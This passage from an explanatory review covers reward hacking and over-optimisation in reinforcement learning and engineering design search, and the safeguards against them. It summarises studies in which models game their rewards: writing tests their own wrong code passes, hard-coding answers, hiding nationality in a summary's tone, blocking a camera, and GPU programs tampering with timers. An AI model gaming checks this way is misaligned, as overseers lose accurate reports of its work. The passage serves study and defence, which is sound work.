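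Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the two kinds of error. Random noise reduces α, because part of the optimisation selects answers that scored well by chance. As the bracket calculation showed, normally distributed noise can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. One of their examples is a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and then rewards excessive length. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

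A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from a better level, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both. Pan and colleagues saw a different pattern, possibly because their larger agents could carry out manoeuvres that the smaller ones couldn't, while both language models could already write the kinds of answer that the proxy scored too highly. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

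### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in K. Over-optimisation therefore does not require a separate reward model.

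Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from the same normal distribution. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

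where σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons, 4.5σ with 10,000 and 4.9σ with 100,000. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only about half a standard deviation. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

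They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The difference between the two logarithmic curves is too small to show which is correct. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when the comparisons contained no noise.

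The exact limits probably don't transfer to engineering. Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of one answer can't be used to predict the quality of another. But a 3.1 mm plate behaves much like a 3.0 mm plate, so one simulation also gives a surrogate information about similar designs. The surrogate can then support more optimisation than the formula allows, as long as the search stays close to designs that the engineer has simulated.

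### Do agents hack dense rewards more than sparse ones?

Yang and colleagues argue that each shaping term gives a model one more thing to exploit. They also note that a sparse reward can let a model reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, while step rewards can guide its intermediate steps. Both arguments are plausible, but Yang and colleagues test neither.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on medium and hard programming problems for 400 updates, using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. They repeated each run ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. The evaluator called a test function that the model could define itself, and this loophole let the model write a test that its own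 wrong answer would pass.

Under the sparse reward, a program earned 3 points if it passed all the tests and nothing for passing only some. Under the dense reward, it earned a share of the 3 points for each test passed. In both cases it earned another half point if the code compiled.

Hacking took over slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the amount of hacking was almost the same, and the models trained on the dense reward were only slightly better at solving problems honestly.

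The first hack did not appear later. If the delay is real, the hack took longer to spread because partial credit raised the average reward that GRPO compares it with. A hack that is the only success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of 3.9, like the lone copy among failed GPU programs. If eight of the other attempts pass 60% of the tests and earn partial credit, the hack's advantage falls to 1.9, so each update still reinforces it, but less strongly.

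Partial credit also made training collapse in two dense-reward runs, one of them in a version without the loophole. The model's answers suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit, and the model stopped solving problems. Wong and colleagues think this happened because GRPO compares answers only within one problem, so a partly correct answer to an easy problem can have a more negative advantage than a rambling answer to a hard one. They saw no such collapse with the sparse reward unless they also used a monitor to penalise hacking.

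An earlier study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), found a larger effect. It covered 600 training runs in five custom environments and varied three properties of the reward. Dense rewards lowered the frequency of hacking by 18.7%, complex rewards raised it by 9.4%, and close agreement with the true objective lowered it most, by 31.2%. The evidence is weak because Shihab and colleagues give little detail on how they made a reward denser or more complex. But the result suggests how both arguments could be right. Shaping often adds both frequent feedback and extra reward terms. The feedback may help an agent find the intended solution, while the extra terms give it more ways to avoid that solution.

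The coding experiment doesn't settle the question for design search, mainly because its dense reward was still given only once, at the end. The model could not collect it repeatedly, as the slide designer could with its review tool or the mathematics model with its empty steps. Partial credit also added no new measure, since both rewards used the same tests. The hack exploited the evaluator, which was equally vulnerable under either reward. In the bracket example, this would be like comparing two ways of using a faulty stress simulation to grade a finished part, rather than comparing a reward after each of thirty changes with a single reward at the end.

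A fair test for design would keep the simulator, the agent and the number of simulations fixed, vary only the step rewards, and judge the finished designs by a more accurate method. MaskPlace did part of this when it compared step rewards with a single final reward, but it measured success by the same wirelength that it rewarded, so it could not have detected over-optimisation.

Until someone runs such a test, the reward formula is a better guide than how often the agent is rewarded. Undiscounted rewards for changes in the score add no incentives beyond those of a single reward for the final score, but a bonus for each successful action does.

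### Predicting when hacking will take over

How soon an agent exploits a flaw in its reward depends on more than the flaw itself. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and defined the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all changed the onset, which also varied between runs with identical settings.

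They built a simulator of the training process that ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. It repeats three steps:

1. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts from these probabilities.
2. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, much as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, including those outside the batch.

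The simulator learns the size of these updates from real training runs. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the team predicted the onset for eight new training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each new set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulator probably did better because it averages over 100 simulated runs, and an average of only five real runs is noisier.

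Hacking began earlier when there were more attempts per problem, much as a search finds more degenerate shapes as it scores more designs. Training can reinforce a hack only after it has appeared, and a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain one. If one attempt in 500 is a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one about 3% of the time, and a group of 64 about 12% of the time.

Hacking also began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers become rare once only hard problems remain, so hacks face less competition. Wong and colleagues found that training on an easier set of problems throughout reduced hacking, and extending those runs from 400 to 800 updates did not increase it. More training therefore doesn't always widen the gap. If honest solutions are common enough, they can keep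 a rare hack from spreading.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the models were slightly better at solving problems legitimately before hacking began.

The simulator also estimates which hacks spread from one problem to others. In one environment, the model could see a few example tests, and ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass them were fairly common. Programs with answers written directly into the code were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. One such program, for a grid-colouring problem, returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid and zero for nearly every other size. These programs probably came to dominate because the same trick works on any problem with visible tests, while an ordinary mistake is specific to one problem.

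A similar simulator might help with an agent that trains on many related design tasks, such as amplifiers with different targets. But Deng and colleagues tested only programming problems, and the method needs example runs with hacks that a detector can already recognise. An engineer who can recognise a simulator error that reliably will usually do better to fix it, and the method does not reveal errors that nobody has found.

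## Limiting how far the agent optimises the proxy

If a harder search is more likely to find the proxy's errors, an engineer can limit how hard the agent searches or keep it near designs for which the proxy is reliable. Most standard safeguards do one or the other. They rely on the proxy ranking familiar designs well and being wrong mainly about strange ones, like a simulation that understates stress only at very sharp corners. They help much less if the proxy is also wrong about ordinary designs. For example, a simulation that omits vibration overrates thin brackets with ordinary shapes, so an agent that only considers ordinary shapes can still produce a bracket that cracks.

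### A charge for leaving the reference policy

The usual safeguard for language models is the KL penalty, which the slide designer's training lacked. The engineer chooses a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the form that Wang and colleagues give in their survey. Here π is the policy in training, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. If the agent produces a whole design y in one go, the best policy under this objective gives it a probability proportional to

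π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the proxy reward. Each design starts from its reference probability, and a higher reward multiplies that probability by a larger factor.

Suppose the reference policy proposes three brackets. The plain one has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1, and the ribbed one has 2 for both. The sharp-cornered one has a proxy reward of 5 but a true value of 0, because it breaks.

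| Policy | Plain | Ribbed | Sharp-cornered | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.28 |
| β = 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 1.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 0.15 |

No value of β raises the average true value noticeably above 1.32 here, because any β that favours the ribbed bracket favours the sharp-cornered one even more. But the penalty works well when the reference policy almost never produces an exploit. If the reference policy proposed the sharp-cornered bracket only once in a million times, β = 0.5 would give the ribbed bracket a probability of 76% and an average true value of 1.76.

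*CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a KL penalty on a CAD task. The model takes a 3D mesh of a part and rebuilds it as a CAD program, one operation at a time. The reward after each operation is the overlap between the solid built so far and the target, as a share of their combined volume. The model trained with a KL penalty had a higher average overlap on samples of 1,000 parts from each of three collections, but this advantage disappeared on the full test sets.

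| Test set | Before reinforcement learning | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 0.917 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Fusion 360 | 0.888 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| MCB | 0.752 | 0.883 | 0.882 |

The team attributed the remaining differences to noise and left the penalty out of the final model. This was an easy case, though, because overlap with a known target is close to the task's actual goal and leaves little to exploit. They also trained on a different score, which measures whether surfaces match in position and direction. On the MCB sample, that score rose from 0.686 to 0.729, while the overlap fell from 0.803 to 0.759 and the typical distance between the two surfaces doubled. A KL penalty might have changed that result, but they report no run that combines it with this score.

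*ODIN* (2024) studies a chatbot reward model known to overrate long answers. A stronger KL penalty kept the answers from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to where it started, and the model's answers won fewer comparisons.

### When there is no good reference policy

A small network that sizes trusses or amplifiers starts with random weights, so its initial policy is close to random. If the reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability, the KL penalty depends only on how predictable the agent's choices are. With nine possible changes per step, as in the resonator task, an agent that always makes one particular change incurs a penalty of β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, per step. Over thirty steps the total is about 66β, whether the agent is building an excellent design or exploiting the simulator.

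An engineer could instead use past design work or a conventional optimiser as the reference, which makes more sense but discourages new ideas. A policy that always produces a design with a reference probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8β.

A pre-trained language model is a ready-made reference, but it may already produce reward hacks. If a tenth of the GPU programs it writes only appear to replace the original code, the KL penalty does not penalise the agent for producing them at the same rate.

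### Penalising unusual designs instead of unusual actions

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in its designs. Suppose an agent raises or lowers one dimension by 0.1 mm at each of 2,000 steps. If the reference policy does both equally often, the dimension typically ends within about 4.5 mm of where it began. If the agent instead lowers it 55% of the time, its average KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.005 per step, but the dimension ends 20 mm lower on average.

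*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) defines reward hacking relative to a trusted policy, called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Because the proxy may be very wrong in places the base policy never reaches, the method penalises the agent for differing from the base policy in which states it visits and what it does there.

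They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

with both gains measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. To find χ², take each state and action that the agent visits, divide the agent's visit frequency by the base policy's, average these ratios over the agent's visits, and subtract 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If the average ratio is 3, χ² is 2 and the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the ratio is 5, the bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

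Three of the test settings come from Pan and colleagues' work on faulty proxies. The fourth is a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy rewards the robot too highly for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
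|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. The penalty on visits beat the penalty on actions in all four settings, most clearly for insulin, where slightly smaller doses eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the COVID setting, the penalty on visits still achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

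These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Finding that strength requires measuring the true reward repeatedly, and an engineer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They instead train the agent against the least favourable true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, and choose r by how well the agent does in that worst case.

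Their agents did better than the original method's in the worst case, which is unsurprising because that is what they optimise, and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found a practical fault in the original method. Its second network, which estimates the visit ratios, had trained too little, so agents could enter states that the base policy never visits without receiving the full penalty. Training that network for longer greatly reduced the problem.

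In design search, a penalty on visits can also keep the agent away from the best design. If the best bracket has four flanges and a window in the back plate, but the base policy has never cut that window, the bracket's visit frequency is zero. The bound then gives no assurance about the bracket, and the penalty keeps the agent away from it as strongly as from a simulator error.

### Stopping before the true objective falls

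In Gao and colleagues' curves, the true reward peaks while the proxy is still rising, which suggests stopping at the peak. But the peak is hard to find without measuring the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak geometrically and derives a stopping rule from that explanation.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is higher the further its point lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both returns. Once training reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the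 true return.

A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first improve the true objective and then worsen it. Suppose x is a bracket's fatigue life and y is its stiffness under a steady load. The engineer cares only about x, but the proxy is 0.5x + 0.87y, whose gradient is 60 degrees from the x-axis. The material limits x + 0.3y to 1, and y can't exceed 2. Starting at zero, the agent follows the proxy's gradient until it reaches the first limit at x = 0.66 and y = 1.14. From there it can raise the proxy only by giving up fatigue life for stiffness, and it finishes at x = 0.40 and y = 2.

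The agent stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, where θ is the largest angle the engineer considers possible. Here the length is 1, so for θ = 60° the threshold is 0.87. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.69, so the agent stops at the corner, where fatigue life is 0.66. If the engineer wrongly assumed an angle of at most 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and the agent would continue until fatigue life reached 0.40.

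Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids and decision trees. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

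They suggest estimating the angle θ from expert judgement or another costly evaluation of the true objective. For example, a stent team could compare its reduced model with the detailed one on a few designs. But θ depends on all the states a policy could visit, including shapes nobody has simulated in detail. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Scoring uncertain designs low

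Pessimism lets the search continue but marks down designs for which the surrogate model has little training data. One way to do this is to train an ensemble of surrogates on the same simulations and score each design by the worst prediction, or by the average prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The surrogates tend to agree near the simulated designs and disagree further away.

In the earlier plate example, a straight line through the results for 4 mm and 5 mm plates let the agent thin the plate to 1.22 mm. An exponential curve fits the same two results just as well, but predicts a stress of 346 megapascals at that thickness, over the limit of 200. An agent that must keep both predictions within the limit stops at 2.45 mm. The real stress there is 267 megapascals, so the plate is still too thin, though much less so than before. Both surrogates underestimate the stress in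 thin plates, and taking the higher prediction can't correct an error they share. For instance, if none of the simulations includes vibration, no surrogate in the ensemble will predict the cracks it causes in a bracket.

Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble of reward models in the language model part of their worst-case experiments. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy, and its worst-case return was lower than their own method's. This result comes from one setting with a very small proxy model, but it fits the idea that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

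Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, need only one surrogate. They are meant for an engineer who has a fixed collection of past designs and can't run new simulations. During training, a program repeatedly searches for designs that the current surrogate rates highly, and the training loss becomes

prediction error + α × (average score of the designs found − average score of the known designs).

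The second term lowers the scores of the designs the search finds. If α is too small, the surrogate still overrates thin plates. If it is too large, no new plate scores better than the ones already simulated, so the search achieves nothing. Without new simulations, the engineer has little evidence for choosing α.

### Limits and caps in place of weighted penalties

If breaking a requirement only incurs a weighted penalty, the agent will break it whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the penalty. Suppose the reward is the weight saved in grams minus half a point for each megapascal of stress over the limit of 200. Thinning the plate from 2.83 to 2.5 mm raises the stress to 256 MPa, which incurs a penalty of 28 points. If it also saves 60 grams, exceeding the limit increases the agent's reward by 32 points.

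A hard constraint stops the agent from trading higher stress for lower weight, because the program rejects any finished bracket whose stress exceeds 200 megapascals, however light it is. The engineer should apply the constraint only to the finished bracket, because applying it at every step would stop the agent from cutting the window before adding the flanges. The constraint also relies on simulated stress, so a bracket with an overstressed sharp corner will pass if the mesh misses the stress there.

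Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely replace the problem of writing a reward with the problem of writing the constraints. This objection is strong when the goal is vague, such as giving a helpful answer, but weaker in engineering, where many requirements are already limits, such as the maximum shortening of a stent.

Caps limit the reward itself. In both the amplifier rewards and the Clip remedy for mathematics models, the cap is zero, so the agent can't make up for one failure by overdoing something else. *ODIN* includes tests of a cap that kept the whole reward between −c and c. A well-chosen c improved the results, but finding one took careful tuning, and a c of 1 could hinder learning.

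In the three-bracket example, with β = 0.5 and a cap of 3, the sharp-cornered bracket's probability falls from 91% to 16%, and the average true value rises from 0.15 to 1.47. With a cap of 1, all three brackets earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. The engineer therefore needs to know roughly the highest score a design can earn without exploiting the proxy. Physics sometimes sets this limit. For example, a resonator can't absorb more than all of the sound.

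Fixing the proxy worked better than tuning the cap or penalising length. *ODIN* gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to track answer length, and discarded that one before reinforcement learning. This needed less tuning and gave better answers at a given length, but it relied on already knowing that length was the source of the error.

### Choosing at random among the best designs

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as an alternative to searching for the highest score. A program takes designs from a trusted source, such as a generator that an engineer has used for years, and ranks them by the proxy. It then keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those designs at random.

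If q is 10%, the agent is at most ten times as likely to choose any given design as the trusted source is to produce it. The expected harm from the chosen design is therefore at most ten times the source's average harm, or 1/q times in general. Suppose one in 10,000 of the source's designs would collapse but gets a top score from the simulator. With q at 1%, the chance of choosing such a design is at most 1%. A search that takes the best of 10,000 designs from the source would find and choose one 63% of the time.

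In the three-bracket example with q at 10%, the quantiliser keeps the sharp-cornered bracket (1% of the source) and fills the other 9% with ribbed ones. The average true value is 1.80, compared with 1.32 for the best KL penalty. The quantiliser does better because it uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards, so a false reward of 500 does no more damage than a false reward of 5. With q at 1%, however, only the sharp-cornered bracket remains and the average true value is zero. The engineer therefore has to set q well above the share of designs that the proxy badly overrates, which requires some idea of that share.

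The method also lowers performance when the proxy is accurate. If quality follows a normal distribution and the proxy is exact, a random pick from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

If the agent works step by step, a quantiliser should sample complete designs rather than individual actions. Picking from the better half of the actions at each of thirty steps can make one particular sequence 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely, which makes the bound useless. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilisers as an alternative to their penalty but leave them out of their main comparison, so the case for them here rests on the arithmetic.

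### Rewarding each step for what an overseer can foresee

Some exploits take several steps to set up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for the early steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the later rewards that it makes possible. MONA credits it only with

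r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but has to judge the action without seeing what comes of it.

Suppose the bracket agent can change the simulation's mesh as well as the shape. Coarsening the mesh earns nothing at first, but it lets the agent gain 10 points at the next step with a sharp corner that the mesh no longer resolves. Ordinary training gives the coarsening credit for those 10 points. Under MONA, the coarsening earns only the overseer's approval, and an engineer who sees no use for it will give none, even without noticing the exploit. In the same way, the agent no longer has a reason to thicken a plate just to collect a point for thinning it again.

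MONA doesn't help with single-step exploits, such as a sharp corner that the original mesh already fails to resolve. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend combining MONA with other safeguards.

In the MONA experiment closest to design work, a language model defined its own tests, much as some design agents set up their own simulations. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then a solution. It earned one reward for correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and another for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed. With the same rewards, MONA led to lower scores on the model's own tests but higher scores on separate tests it had not written.

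In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training led the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA did not.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and recording the result, the model in training learned to pass nationality to the frozen one, and the hacking returned. Design agents face the same risk because the obvious way to judge an unfinished bracket is to let an optimiser complete it and simulate the result, which would bring the simulator's errors back into the reward for every early step.

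MONA keeps the agent from learning long-range plans that the overseer can't foresee. An engineer who understands why the agent is taking a design apart can approve the first steps of path B. But a detour whose benefit would surprise the engineer gets no reward until the design improves, and under MONA the earlier steps get no reward for that improvement. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a detour to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose exploits people could usually still detect and correct.

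Their third experiment is a small grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. With MONA and exact approval, it hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned predictors, which are closer to what an engineer would have. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may not have learned enough to hack. The results therefore don't show whether a learned overseer is safe.

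Kabisov and colleagues also train their CAD model one operation at a time, although they do it to reduce computation and take the reward from the measured overlap. An operation gets no reward for what it makes possible later. This might explain one of the failures they describe, in which the first operation uses the wrong plane, later ones add material that improves the overlap slightly, and the model never goes back to correct the mistake. They did not train a version on whole sequences for comparison, so the short horizon may not be the cause.

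## Checking designs with evaluations the agent was not trained on

Limiting the search makes hacking less likely, but the engineer still has to check whether the finished design is good. The training reward can't be used for this check because it rises whether the agent finds a better design or an error in the score.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an error that improved a system's measured accuracy. One language model rated code from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the first model's instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program couldn't read the format of the resulting ratings, so it silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original ratings, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system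 adopted that rewrite as its best version. A person found the fault by reading the instructions.

### What an independent check needs

A useful check makes different errors from the training score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 brackets have a sharp corner where the training simulator understates the stress. The same simulator would pass all 50 again. Another company's simulator would probably pass most of them too if its mesh elements were as large. If a simulation with a finer mesh missed one in ten of these corners, it would pass only five of the brackets.

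The engineer also has to keep the results out of training. If the engineer adds results from the finer mesh to the reward, the agent will learn to produce designs with corners that the finer mesh misses.

Finally, the check must be accurate enough to take precedence over the training score. Suppose 190 of 200 finalist brackets are sound and ten are faulty, and the check classifies 90% of each group correctly. It rejects nine faulty brackets but also 19 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. These mistakes matter little if sound brackets are plentiful, but if sound brackets are rare, rejected ones should be given a better test rather than discarded.

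An inaccurate check can do damage when its result is final. In one of Wahi's systems, a data-loading error caused a contract that lacked required tax clauses to be labelled compliant. The model correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions.

Wahi lets fixed, mechanical checks overrule a language model's approval, but never the reverse. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The rule should suit engineering well, because a program can measure most requirements on a bracket or an amplifier.

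### From validity rules to a prototype

The most trustworthy tests usually take too many resources to run on every design, so it makes sense to run less demanding tests first and save the most trustworthy ones for the designs that pass.

For the bracket, the stage that takes the least computation checks a set of validity rules. The solid must be closed, the bolt holes must be in the right places, and no wall may be thinner than the workshop can make. Passing these rules is only weak evidence that the part works. *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks in which agents reconstruct printed circuit boards, exists because a board can look plausible and have valid files but still fail electrically. Its grading program therefore extracts the copper tracks from the finished board, checks for short circuits and simulates the result.

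Next, the engineer reruns the training simulator on the saved design file, in case the reported score belongs to a different version. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) applies this principle to analog circuits by ignoring the agent's reported values and retesting the submitted files.

After that comes a finer mesh or a different solver, which would catch errors like the understated stress in Tosca's plate.

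The fourth stage tests the design under varied conditions. The bracket might be tested with a heavier pump, under vibration, or with a manufacturing error that leaves it 0.1 mm too thin. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) similarly tests the layout of a five-transistor amplifier with electrical loads of 0.1, 1 and 5 picofarads and under varied manufacturing conditions, supply voltages and temperatures.

The last stage is a test of a prototype on a real wall with a running pump. Only this stage can reveal an effect missing from all the simulations.

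The table follows 1,000 candidate brackets through these stages. All the prices and pass rates are invented.

| Stage | Brackets tested | Price each | Total | Brackets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity rules | 1,000 | $0.01 | $10 | 600 |
| Training simulator | 600 | $1 | $600 | 60 |
| Finer mesh | 60 | $20 | $1,200 | 30 |
| Varied loads and dimensions | 30 | $200 | $6,000 | 6 |
| Prototype | 6 | $3,000 | $18,000 | 3 |

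The whole process costs $25,810, while building prototypes of all 1,000 brackets would cost $3 million. A stage is worth including if it saves more in later stages than it costs. The finer mesh costs $20 per bracket and eliminates a $200 test for half of them, so it saves an average of $100 per bracket in later testing.

An agent can also ration computationally demanding tests during the search. In *Simulation-Aware In-Context Policy Improvement for LLM-Aided Analog Layout Refinement* (2026), a language model adjusts a circuit layout over 30 rounds. A program calculates the wires' unwanted resistance and capacitance every round, but simulates the finished layout only every third round. Each design therefore needs up to 31 of the less demanding calculations but only 11 simulations.

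The weak point of this scheme is the second stage, which uses the training score to discard 540 valid brackets. If that score ranks designs badly, the best one may never be tested accurately. With the six BlackParrot layouts, a limit of 1.0 on the proxy cost would have kept only the two with the worst timing and discarded the human expert's, which had the best timing. Wang and colleagues found that such mismatches are common in chip placement.

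An engineer can check for this problem by also sending ten randomly chosen rejects to the finer mesh, for another $200. If 30% of the rejects were good enough to pass, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 97% of the time.

### How many finished chips pass

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on complete chip designs. In each of the benchmark's 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks, the agent has to turn a specification into a physical layout. Independent evaluators run functional tests and physical checks on the submitted files. For digital circuits they also analyse timing and power after layout, and for analogue circuits they simulate the design with the resistance and capacitance of its actual wiring.

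Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the final digital submissions and 35.2% of the final analogue submissions qualified. The totals are consistent with each agent attempting each task twice, which would mean that 72 of 288 digital submissions and 38 of 108 analogue ones qualified.

A submission can fail without being a hack. The agents had trouble anticipating how one design stage affects the next, repairing faults already diagnosed, and preserving working designs and earlier gains. Saving a copy of the best verified design would help with the last problem. The successful runs improved their designs substantially, so the agents could optimise a chip when they kept it valid.

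Wong also scores the path to the final design. The score, called Optimization Trajectory Quality, averages the best verified quality so far over the computing work of the run, then discounts the result by the share of checkpoints that passed. If the discount is a simple multiplication, the formula is

p × ∫₀¹ b(w) dw,

where b(w) is the best verified quality by the time the agent has done a share w of the work, and p is the share of checkpoints that passed.

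Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. One agent reaches 0.6 after 20% of its work, stays there and never submits an invalid checkpoint, so it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Another reaches 0.95 after 60% of its work. It scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 if all its checkpoints are valid, or 0.19 if half of them were invalid while it rebuilt the design.

This is a sensible way to compare how efficiently agents work, and the benchmark reports the quality of the delivered design separately. As a training reward, however, it would have the same fault as rewarding the current score at every step. The agent would learn to settle for a score of 0.6 early and avoid any rebuild that makes the design temporarily invalid.

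An agent trained on this score might also find ways to raise it without improving the chip. If repeated checkpoints count, an agent with five valid checkpoints out of ten could submit 40 copies of a valid one, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 and its score from 0.19 to 0.34. If the program divides by the run's own total work, the agent could also raise its score by running useless computations after finding its best design. In a ten-hour run, a design of quality 0.95 found after six hours contributes 0.38 before the discount. Fifty more hours of useless work would raise that to 0.86.

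A fixed work budget and a rule against counting duplicates would close both loopholes. Quality would be harder to fake, because the evaluators test the submitted files.

### Protecting the score from the agent

Independent evaluation is of little use if the agent can interfere with it. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) match known exploits in GPU programming with specific defences. They ran an optimising agent on all 235 tasks in their benchmark. The table shows the four most common exploits.

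| What the program does | Defence | Submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates at lower precision than the task requires | Tighter limits on numerical error | 259 |
| Replaces the timing function | Check that the function is still at its original memory address | 134 |
| Hides work from the timer in an extra stream | Ban extra streams | 100 |
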